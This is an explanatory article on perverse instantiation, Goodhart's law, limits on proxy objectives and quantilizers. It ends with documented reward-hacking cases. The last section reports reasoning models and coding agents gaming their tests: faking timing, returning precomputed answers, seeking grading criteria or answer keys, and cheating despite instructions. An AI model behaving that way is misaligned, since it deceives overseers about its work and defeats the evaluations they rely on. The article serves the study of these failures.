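# Perverse instantiation of terminal goals, and whether restricting an agent to typical actions can block it

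## What perverse instantiation means

Perverse instantiation means satisfying a goal exactly as it was specified, but in a way that defeats what the people who specified it intended. The term is used in the literature on advanced artificial intelligence, where the worry is that a capable enough machine will find ways of meeting a goal that nobody thought to rule out. *New paper*, a 2015 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, gives a medical example. The post announced a paper by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher. In the example, an AI system whose task is to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by "increasing the rate of some other terminal illness". This would leave people worse off, but cancer rates would fall because people who die of something else in middle age do not live long enough to get most cancers.

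Taylor's proposed filter, the quantilizer, would pick a plan at random from the best-scoring of the actions that a trusted source, such as a human expert, would plausibly take. Hardly any doctor or health official would spread one fatal disease to prevent another, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to pick that plan, however well it scored.

### Bostrom's definition and the smile example

The usual source for the term is *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far outstrip human ability. Wolf-Brenner quotes and criticises Bostrom's definition in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*. Under that definition, the AI finds a way to meet its final goal as written, but one that "violates the intentions of the programmers". *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on the book, traces the idea back to King Midas and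 stories about genies, and says it had appeared in fiction about intelligent machines by 1947.

Bostrom's first example is the goal "make us smile". The programmers presumably have jokes in mind, but the AI paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile, which produces more smiling than jokes could. If the programmers foresee this and change the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles", the AI instead stimulates the part of the brain's motor cortex that controls those muscles. Changing the goal to happiness does not help much, since electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres would meet that goal too.

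Each repair blocks only the route the developers thought of. The cancer goal is no easier to patch. If the developers forbid the AI to raise the rate of any other illness, it could cause fatal accidents instead. If they forbid it to shorten lives at all, it could sterilise people en masse, which would in time leave fewer people to fall ill. (Wolf-Brenner gives a similar example, in which an AI reduces maternal mortality by sterilising all men.) Giving the AI a second, protective goal does not obviously help either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that a perfectly specified safety goal would remove most of the danger, but predicts that in practice the two goals would conflict and the AI would find loopholes in the protective one. Bostrom advises staying worried even about a goal in which nobody can find a flaw, because the AI may search better than its programmers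 do.

Bostrom agrees that a machine that clever might know that nobody meant "smile" in this way, but he argues that the knowledge need not change what it does. Its goal is to make people happy, and it would use what it knows about the programmers' intentions only to serve that goal, for instance by seeming obedient until nobody can switch it off. John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports Richard Loosemore's objection that this argument assumes one style of building AI, which developers need not follow. The objection has some force, because Bostrom's answer shows only that understanding people is not enough to make a machine act on what they meant. Someone might still build a machine that does so, and Bostrom himself leaves that possibility open. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats such an agent as a serious option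 that could catch subtleties of language which cruder systems miss, but cautions that what people intend may be mistaken, even when they express it clearly.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, argue that better concepts alone do not prevent perverse instantiation. They take an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which an AI makes all people happy by killing everyone, because "all people are happy" is trivially true when no people exist. They first blame the word "happy", which psychologists would replace with a richer notion of well-being, but they find that perverse solutions remain even if the AI is asked to make all people flourish. The AI could still kill everyone, or it could secretly kill all but a few people who were flourishing and unaware of the genocide. Their remedy is to score the whole path from the starting state through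 the action to the outcome, as people today would judge it. This would catch a plan to eliminate cancer by killing everyone, provided somebody had scored that path beforehand, but they concede that people cannot do this for every possible future.

Bostrom lists perverse instantiation among what he calls malignant failures, which cause an existential catastrophe and so leave no chance to try again. Another is infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal, even if the goal is as modest as settling a mathematical conjecture. A third is mind crime, in which an AI creates simulated minds detailed enough to suffer and then mistreats or deletes them.

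### Goals, scores and hidden costs

A terminal goal, which Bostrom calls a final goal, is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. For the cancer AI, a lower cancer rate is the terminal goal, while money, laboratory space and its own continued operation are instrumental. Spreading the second disease is also instrumental, because it matters to the AI only as a way to lower the cancer rate. MIRI treats harmful instrumental goals, such as seizing control of resources, as a separate danger, because a very wide range of terminal goals would give an agent a reason to pursue them. In perverse instantiation, the AI achieves the terminal goal itself, but in a form its designers would reject.

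Saying that a machine has a goal need not imply that it has desires. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, some participants argued that AI has no true goals. Another replied that even a mere simulator of language can carry out harmful actions that no human intended, and chose to count this as pursuing a goal. The cancer case relies only on this loose sense of "goal".

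Economists and AI researchers usually make the idea precise with expected utility. Utility is a number assigned to each possible outcome, higher for better ones. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

This example uses invented figures. The developers tell the cancer AI to raise a score equal to the percentage by which yearly cancer cases fall. A screening programme has an even chance of cutting cases by 40 or 20 per cent, so its expected score is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30. Spreading a fatal heart disease has a 90 per cent chance of cutting cases by 80 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of doing nothing, so its expected score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72. An AI that maximizes its expected score would therefore spread the heart disease.

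U is a proxy score, the number the agent is told to raise, and it only approximates what people want. The hidden cost, c, is the harm an action does that the proxy score leaves out, so the action's real worth is U − c. Suppose the screening programme has a hidden cost of 5, for false alarms and needless biopsies, and the deaths from heart disease come to 10,000 on the same scale. The first plan is then worth 25 and the second −9,928, so the ranking reverses. If the developers could list every harm and its size, they could subtract them all from U and solve the problem. When they forbid one harmful method, they move one item from c into U and leave the rest of c unchanged.

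*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a mathematical treatment of quantilizers, similarly assumes that the cost is an unknown function of the action and never falls below zero, so an action can be worse than its score suggests but never better. Taylor's example is an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and which doesn't care whether it causes a crash. In this example, U is the winnings and c is the damage to everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* warns that even an objective that is almost right can have a disastrous optimum.

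Hidden cost also helps with a difficulty that Wolf-Brenner raises about Bostrom's wording. People use AI largely because it finds solutions they have not thought of, and nobody can intend a particular solution before knowing it. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished spectators and its own developers with Move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The program estimated that a human would have played the move about one time in 10,000. It would be absurd to call Move 37 a perverse instantiation, but it was one if every method the designers did not specifically intend violates their intentions. Wolf-Brenner suspects that the definition conflates "unintended" with "unanticipated", which looks right. Move 37 won within the rules and harmed nobody, so its hidden cost was roughly zero, whereas the cancer plan would be perverse even if the developers had foreseen it in detail.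 A human expert would very rarely choose either of them, which is a problem for any remedy based on how typical an action is.

### Incompetence, misuse and wrongly learned goals

Perverse instantiation requires a competent system. A cancer drug that does not work is a failure of competence, and it leaves the cancer rate unchanged. *Superintelligence 12* illustrates the difference with two mistakes involving a satellite navigator. A driver who types in the wrong address gets skilful directions to the wrong place, while a technician who connects the wires wrongly gets a device that probably does nothing. Perverse instantiation is like the mistyped address, and it gets worse as the system becomes more capable.

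Misuse is also different, because somebody wants the harm. If a government told an AI to infect its enemies with a fatal disease and the AI obeyed, it would be carrying out a wicked instruction as intended. The cancer developers want people to live longer. Their AI need not be malicious either. A participant in the reading group's discussion contrasted such an AI with fictional genies, who deliberately twist a wish to teach a lesson about rash wishing. The kind of AI Bostrom describes does exactly what will achieve its goal, and violates unstated wishes only because they are in the way.

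Perverse instantiation is hardest to distinguish from goal misgeneralisation, in which the developers specify the goal correctly but the system learns a different one that also fit its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that writes software. It learns from human programmers, who compare pairs of its proposed code changes and choose the one that better implements the feature they asked for. It ends up pursuing a different goal, which is to get humans to click the "merge" button that accepts a change. For a long time nobody can tell the difference, because writing useful code is the best way to get the click, but with enough ability the AI may find other ways.

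A cancer AI could also fail in this way. Its developers might reward it for healthy patients, with every relevant harm counted, and it might still learn to pursue short waiting lists, which had always accompanied healthy patients in training. Rewriting the score would not help, because the score was already correct. In a perverse instantiation, by contrast, the agent pursues the goal it was given, but that goal leaves out something important. The distinction matters for the quantilizer, whose design assumes that the agent ranks actions by U.

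### Reward hacking

Researchers who work with trained systems more often speak of reward hacking, or specification gaming, in which a trained system scores highly on its proxy while failing the intended task. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018), drawing on 2016 work by Dario Amodei, describes it as technically satisfying an objective in a way that contradicts unspoken goals, which is very nearly Bostrom's definition in different words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as separate ways developers may introduce misaligned behaviour, so the newer terms still distinguish a faulty score from a wrongly learned goal.

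"Perverse instantiation" and "reward hacking" are still used differently. Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation are thought experiments about a superintelligence with a fixed terminal goal and the power to achieve it. Engineers observe reward hacking in practice, often in weak systems with little at stake. The term describes how a system behaves when it is scored, without specifying its terminal goal, and a program that exploits a bug to collect points may not have one.

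Sources differ on whether perverse instantiation includes wireheading, in which an AI seizes its own reward signal and fixes it at the maximum. Bostrom counts wireheading as a perverse instantiation of the goal "maximise your future reward". *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) lists it as a related but separate issue, and uses "perverse instantiation" for cases such as an AI that must maximise how many humans are smiling and fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans.

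## Why a maximizer picks the perverse strategy

A maximizer takes the available action with the highest proxy score. An action can score highest because it is very good, or because the score greatly overstates how good it is. The more actions an agent compares, the more likely it is to find one whose score is far too high. A more capable agent can compare more actions, so greater ability makes the problem worse, even without malice or misunderstanding on the agent's part.

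### How the highest score selects for errors

A plan's score U is its true worth, U − c, plus an error equal to the hidden cost c. For the plan of spreading heart disease, the error was 10,000.

Suppose an AI scores 10,000 plans whose true worth follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the scores follow the same distribution and are independent of true worth. (Unlike c, these errors can be negative, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The errors average zero, so the score is not biased in favour of any kind of plan.

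The winning plan will nonetheless have a large positive error. With 10,000 plans, the top score will be about 5.4. A score that high is much more likely to come from a fairly high worth plus a fairly high error than from worth alone. Since worth and error follow the same curve, each supplies half of the top score on average, so the winner is worth about 2.7 and the other 2.7 is error. The best plan on the list is worth about 3.9, but the AI will usually pass it over for a plan whose larger error gives it a higher score.

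Smaller errors do less damage. If true worth and error are both normally distributed, the error's expected share of the winning score is the error's variance (the square of its standard deviation) divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error's standard deviation is a third of true worth's, error supplies a tenth of the winning score on average.

Searching through more plans still helps in this example, because the winning plan's true worth keeps rising along with its error. It stops helping if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1 in x², for any x above 1. One plan in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. True worth hardly ever exceeds 4 or 5, so the plan with the largest error wins, and its true worth is close to that of a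 plan picked at random.

| Plans compared | True worth of the best plan | True worth of the winner, normal errors | True worth of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With a million plans and heavy-tailed errors, the winner typically scores around 1,200, and nearly all of that is error. Searching more plans now makes the result worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives the same contrast in general form: normally distributed errors do only weak damage, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores among the top-scoring options correlate with lower true worth.

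Hidden harm plausibly has a heavy-tailed distribution, since most health policies do little damage and a very few could kill millions. But even the heavy-tailed example does not explain the cancer plan. The highest-scoring plan in that example is about as good as an average plan, so it would only waste effort, whereas spreading heart disease is far worse than doing nothing. The example assumes that worth and error are independent. In the cancer case they are not, because the deaths that lower the cancer rate are also the hidden harm. Explaining real harm therefore requires some account of why high-scoring plans would also be very harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops definitions that do not assume independence.

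### Goodhart's law and its forms

The general tendency is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin later reformulated it, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the law into four forms, which often occur together. The example with normal errors is the regressional form. They model the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. They regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure, though they point out that the selected options still have a higher true value than the rest.

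*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because the agent can use Bayes' theorem to correct for the noise. In the example, an agent that knew the spread of the errors could halve every score and would then expect the right amount, 2.7 instead of 5.4. But it would still choose the same plan, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged. The correction changes the choice only if the agent knows that some scores are less reliable than others.

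In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, optimization pushes the world into a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal fails. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. A formula fitted to ordinary cases may be too simple, leaving out terms that are negligible in those cases but important at the extremes. Or the relationship itself may change past some point, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the atmospheric boundary layer. A rule that is exactly right for lower altitudes can therefore be wrong for higher ones.

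The cancer plan has this form. In ordinary health policy, a falling cancer rate is a good sign because it comes from things like less smoking and earlier treatment. Nobody in the records lowered the rate by killing people of working age, so the records contain no warning that an 80 per cent fall might mean something else. *Embedded Agency* says that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful. It also says that "typical" outputs avoid extremal failures, an idea that quantilizers rely on.

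Causal failures happen when an agent changes the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher can change grades without teaching anyone anything, and an AI could likewise edit the cancer register. Adversarial failures involve a second party with different aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

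### Goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) offer an explanation, based on limited resources, of why high scores come with large losses. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up some of the limited resources, so nobody can have unlimited amounts of everything. The machine eventually maximizes a proxy that counts some attributes and omits at least one.

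Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since well-being is very hard to measure.

Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100) and gives a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the two attributes in the proxy, it can reach a point where all four attributes are at 5 and the total is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is only 10 at that point, and it can rise to about 14.1 if the whole budget goes to revenue and engagement. Diversity and well-being then fall to zero,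 and the total falls to about 14.1, below where it started. These starting figures are invented, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall when they plotted their own version, whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

They first prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. The lowest possible value may be tolerable. In the recommender example it was zero, and people lost only 1.9 units of utility compared with the start.

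Under their main theorem, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually leave people at or below any given level of utility, however low, if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact.) Diminishing returns will usually satisfy the second condition, since each further unit of revenue then adds less to utility while reducing well-being by at least as much as before. Without this condition the guarantee fails, because some incomplete proxy would allow the machine to raise its score without limit while people repeatedly returned to an acceptable level of utility.

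The theorem's least realistic assumption is that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy. Good things often support each other. For example, a hospital that ruins its nurses' health will treat fewer cancer patients, so a weak optimizer would have to look after the nurses. The assumption becomes more plausible as the AI becomes more capable, because an AI that could replace the nurses with machines would no longer need to keep them healthy. The theorem also describes only where optimization ends up. In the recommender example, optimization helps people for some time before it harms them, so good early results are no evidence that the proxy is safe to optimize further.

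Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the machine could hold every omitted attribute fixed, each gain in the proxy would be a real gain. This is hard to do because the list of omitted attributes is long and nobody has written it down. The other way is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it always counts what matters most at the time. This helps only if the machine does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the revisions.

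### How much information a safe objective would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information about human preferences an objective would need before a very capable agent could safely maximize it. They conclude that the amount is prohibitive. If they are right, designers can't solve the problem by leaving less out of the objective.

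An outcome-based, or consequentialist, objective rewards the agent for what happens, regardless of how the agent brought it about. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they match what a human would do. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but they leave the AI free to choose any method.

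In the model, the designer writes the proxy first. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and adopts the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the result with two baselines. The upper baseline is the best expected result of a plan chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. The lower baseline is the result when a highly capable agent maximizes an objective with no information about human preferences. Such an agent would rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. The designer sets a safety threshold between the two baselines, and any result below it counts as a catastrophe.

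"Catastrophe" therefore covers a wide range of outcomes. If the threshold is close to the upper baseline, it includes a result slightly worse than a robot lying on the floor. The definition does show, though, that the danger comes from competence. In another example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy depends on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

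Their central theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about the true preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes that probability highest. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the lower baseline, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. (It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

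Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. One outcome in 1,000 is safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The designer does not know which outcomes are attainable, so it is as if there were a million possible worlds, each with its own menu of attainable outcomes, and the proxy had to rank a safe outcome top in every menu. With no information, the proxy's top outcome is safe one time in 1,000. Raising that to one time in two takes about 4 bits per menu, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A plan chosen blindly can still do well, because they stipulate that plans are safe more often than outcomes are.

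Four million bits is only half a megabyte, which any developer could supply, so the conclusion depends on how large the real quantities are. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes as a contingency plan. But D depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, and if many outcomes are safe, this is less than the information needed to describe one in full. For D to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. That is conceivable if the outcomes include every possible string of computer logs, since almost all of those strings are gibberish, but nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are.

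The theorem also makes strong assumptions. It requires the values of different outcomes to be independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes within a group are equally good. The same formula then holds, with p as the chance of attaining some outcome in the most attainable group.

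They argue that this hardly lowers the requirement, because outcomes in the same group should be attainable in the same environments, which would leave p as small as before. This seems doubtful for broad groups. "The grid runs normally next year" covers countless sequences of logs, and a capable agent could produce one of them in most environments, even though it could almost never produce any particular one. A single group like that makes 1/p close to 1 and removes the multiplier of millions or billions. The theorem shows how a safe objective could require more information than anyone can supply, but no one has shown that the objectives people would write for real systems require that much.

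The same work contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. They consider an agent that maximizes its proxy minus a KL penalty, which increases as the agent diverges, on average, from a reference policy of uninformed but harmless plans. As long as some of these plans turn out better than others, there is some proxy and penalty strength with which the agent does better than the upper baseline, however few bits the designer can supply.

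Marklund and colleagues summarize this by saying that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes, but the theorem is weaker than that. In the proof, the proxy is a faint copy of the true preferences with independent normal noise added, as in the first example above, and optimizing very slightly for higher scores improves the outcome on average. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement, which may be tiny. It also does not specify how strongly to optimize, or guarantee that the errors in a proxy written in practice would be of this kind.

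### Why forbidding one strategy leaves the next

Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can rule out any particular failure once they have identified it, but they place the difficulty in the number of failures nobody has identified. A maximizer makes this worse because, when developers forbid its highest-ranked plan, it moves to the next-highest one rather than to what they intended.

That plan will often resemble the forbidden one, because whatever made the first plan score highly, such as removing people before they are old enough to get cancer, also makes similar plans score highly. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that if developers add a penalty meant to exclude a strategy, the next-best option may be the most similar strategy that does not trigger the penalty. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*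 points out that this replacement may be just as dangerous, and that the problem arises whether developers add a constraint or rewrite the reward.

In the heavy-tailed example, the best of a million plans is worth about 4.9, but errors will typically make more than 20,000 others score higher. Developers who forbade only the top-scoring plan each time would have to do so more than 20,000 times before the AI reached the best one. Real prohibitions can cover whole classes of plans, so fewer are needed, but only if the developers can describe what the bad plans have in common.

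Developers are also poor at guessing which plan will score highest. They tend to picture a good plan that scores well and conclude that the scoring rule is sound, without knowing which other plans score higher. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes this mistake and suggests that when a scoring rule differs from human values, the plans that maximize it will be "strange, weird, and extreme".

Even with a modest goal, a maximizer can go to extremes to make success more certain. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, which treats these extreme solutions as a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation, considers a goal worth 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 if not, with no credit for doing more. Suppose the cancer AI scores 1 if yearly cases fall by at least 30 per cent. On the figures given earlier, the screening programme would succeed half the time and spreading heart disease nine times in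 ten, so the AI would again choose heart disease, with an expected score of 0.9 against 0.5. With a target of 20 per cent it would choose screening, since in this example the programme always cuts cases by at least that much. But real plans are never quite certain, and a maximizer would keep looking for ways to raise its chance of success from 99 per cent to 99.9.

The problem there is that the agent still maximizes, even though its goal is modest. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score passes a threshold, so it is not pushed to maximize. If its threshold were an expected fall of 30 per cent, it could choose the screening programme. It could also choose the heart disease plan, with an expected fall of 72 per cent, because the threshold gives it no reason to prefer either.

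### Whether a clever machine would know what people meant

A machine clever enough to spread a disease across a continent could do so even though nobody wanted it to, because, as Bostrom argues, it might know this and not care. This follows from how a maximizer works. The machine uses its knowledge to predict what each plan would lead to, then uses the score to choose among the predictions. Knowledge of what the developers meant informs the predictions but does not lower the plan's score.

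The reply assumes that the goal is fixed before the machine understands anything. Marklund and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where nothing the agent learns about its environment can change its proxy. They accept that the assumption is restrictive and name continual learning of human preferences, including from the environment itself, as a possible way out.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that developers could not fully specify a complicated goal in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips too small to hold paper, or clips so flimsy that they would snap. A superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal is, as Bostrom himself proposes for human values. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard for judging a final goal looks like a deeper final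 goal. To avoid this problem, Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning that the machine tries to fit its possible goals and its beliefs about the world into a consistent whole.

Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards ethics. An agent that plans ahead must treat its future selves as sharing its goals. Software can be copied, split and merged, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and a separate descendant that continues its project. By the same reasoning, the people who built the machine are its predecessors in that project. It would ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. There is no sharp line between its builders' goals and other people's either, so it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, and he thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

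The weakest step in the argument is extending the agent's concern from its successors back to its builders. An agent that wants its goal achieved has an obvious reason to care what its successors will do, because they will be the ones pursuing it. Its builders have already done their part, and the agent could ignore them and still plan with perfect consistency. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a fully coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, since his argument requires several plausible claims to all be true.

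He also makes an exception for simple goals. If somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the dimensions, the machine would have nothing left to work out, and he concedes that people "would still be in serious trouble". This exception covers many cases, because a proxy score is usually a number that somebody can already measure, such as yearly cancer cases. Developers choose such a score because it spares them from defining health.

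Bostrom and Petersen wrote before large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. Bostrom worried, in a passage Petersen quotes, that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operators and memory addresses. Developers can now state a goal in ordinary English, and a language model can explain why giving people heart disease is not an acceptable way to prevent cancer. This resolves much of the older difficulty of getting human concepts into a machine.

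Developers can also put that understanding into the score. Marklund and colleagues describe coding agents rewarded according to people's ratings or a written set of principles. A language model that judged plans this way would give very low scores to the heart disease plan and to many other bad plans that no developer had thought to forbid. It might also supply much of the information their theorem requires, since human writing contains a great deal about what people value. This is probably the best reason to think the problem is easier than it looked in 2014.

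The judge's score would still be a proxy, though, and a maximizer would still look for the plan the judge overrates most. In the heavy-tailed example, 99 errors in 100 are no larger than 10, and the rare enormous ones determine the outcome. A judge could be right about nearly every plan and still give its highest score to a disastrous one. How much a better judge helps depends on how large its worst errors are and how hard the agent searches for them.

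A system that understands an instruction does not necessarily act on that understanding. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of coding agents that modified tests to improve their results, and such agents could presumably have explained what the tests were for. However, a language model trained to imitate people is not a maximizer of outcomes. When developers add training that rewards outcomes, they usually stop it before deploying the system. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system does not explicitly optimize an outcome-based objective once it is in use, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

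## Recorded cases in trained systems

Trained systems have exploited faulty scores for more than thirty years. The early ones were weak and had no information about what their designers wanted. In 2025 and 2026, language models that could correctly describe what their designers wanted also exploited faulty scores.

### Boats, walkers and simulated bodies

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The intended task was to finish the race quickly, but the proxy was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the route. The system steered its boat into a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classes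 this as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. The rewards for hitting targets made circling the best strategy.

OpenAI pointed out that a system that learned by copying people would try to finish the course, since the vast majority of people would. Such a system would also have scored fewer points.

Evolutionary algorithms produced similar results much earlier. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. In 1994, Karl Sims used one to evolve virtual creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to walk and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, which moved them fast enough to score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues,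 2018) collects this story and 31 others from researchers in the field.

The researcher Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This ruled out the towers, but evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung its foot into the air. It scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

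Other evolved systems exploited errors in their simulators. When Sims tried to evolve swimmers, some twitched small body parts very quickly, because his simulator mishandled fast motion and gave them free energy. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored it partly on how little force the aircraft suffered. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. It got a perfect score for a force that would presumably have wrecked a real aircraft, so the harm itself produced the high score, as it did with the cancer plan.

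Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often such cases occur. But they say evolution probably surprises researchers most often when what they actually selected differs from what they meant to select. Experts could often spot the result at once. A geologist said nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could accept one set of high-scoring underground layouts.

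### Reasoning models that cheat on tests

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that several reasoning models cheated on its tasks. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

In one task, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. The proxy score depended on the program's measured speed and on whether its answer matched a known correct one. o3 wrote a program that returned the answer the scorer had already worked out and interfered with the timing, making it seem to run almost instantly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, and more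 than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests the model may have cheated more on the second set because it could see the whole scoring function, although those tasks may also have been harder. Both rates could be too low, since METR's detection methods missed some cases.

Unlike the system that played CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of boats or races, o3 could at least report what people wanted. When METR asked whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes".

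METR also tried adding instructions to a task on which o3 usually cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reproduces the figures. o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95 per cent when told to use methods the designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs for each prompt, that rise could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly did not solve the problem. The figure was still 70 per cent when the prompt presented the work as a contribution to research on Alzheimer's disease, though METR says the model may have recognised the scenario as contrived. These results support Bostrom's point that a machine may understand an intention without acting on it.

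METR gave its human testers a financial incentive to score highly, but it knew of only one who cheated in the way the models did. Compared with these testers, o3's conduct was highly atypical. But the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally saw. If METR had closed off those options, they might have tried cleverer ones.

The cases from 2026 mostly involve coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files over many steps. Rogero, citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks, including by trying to obtain the grading criteria. The METR report is a pilot study of agents used inside four large AI companies. On BrowseComp, a test of finding answers on the web, the same model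 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic found 18 such attempts, two of which succeeded. Few people given a hard research question would suspect that it came from a published benchmark, and even fewer would look for the answer key.

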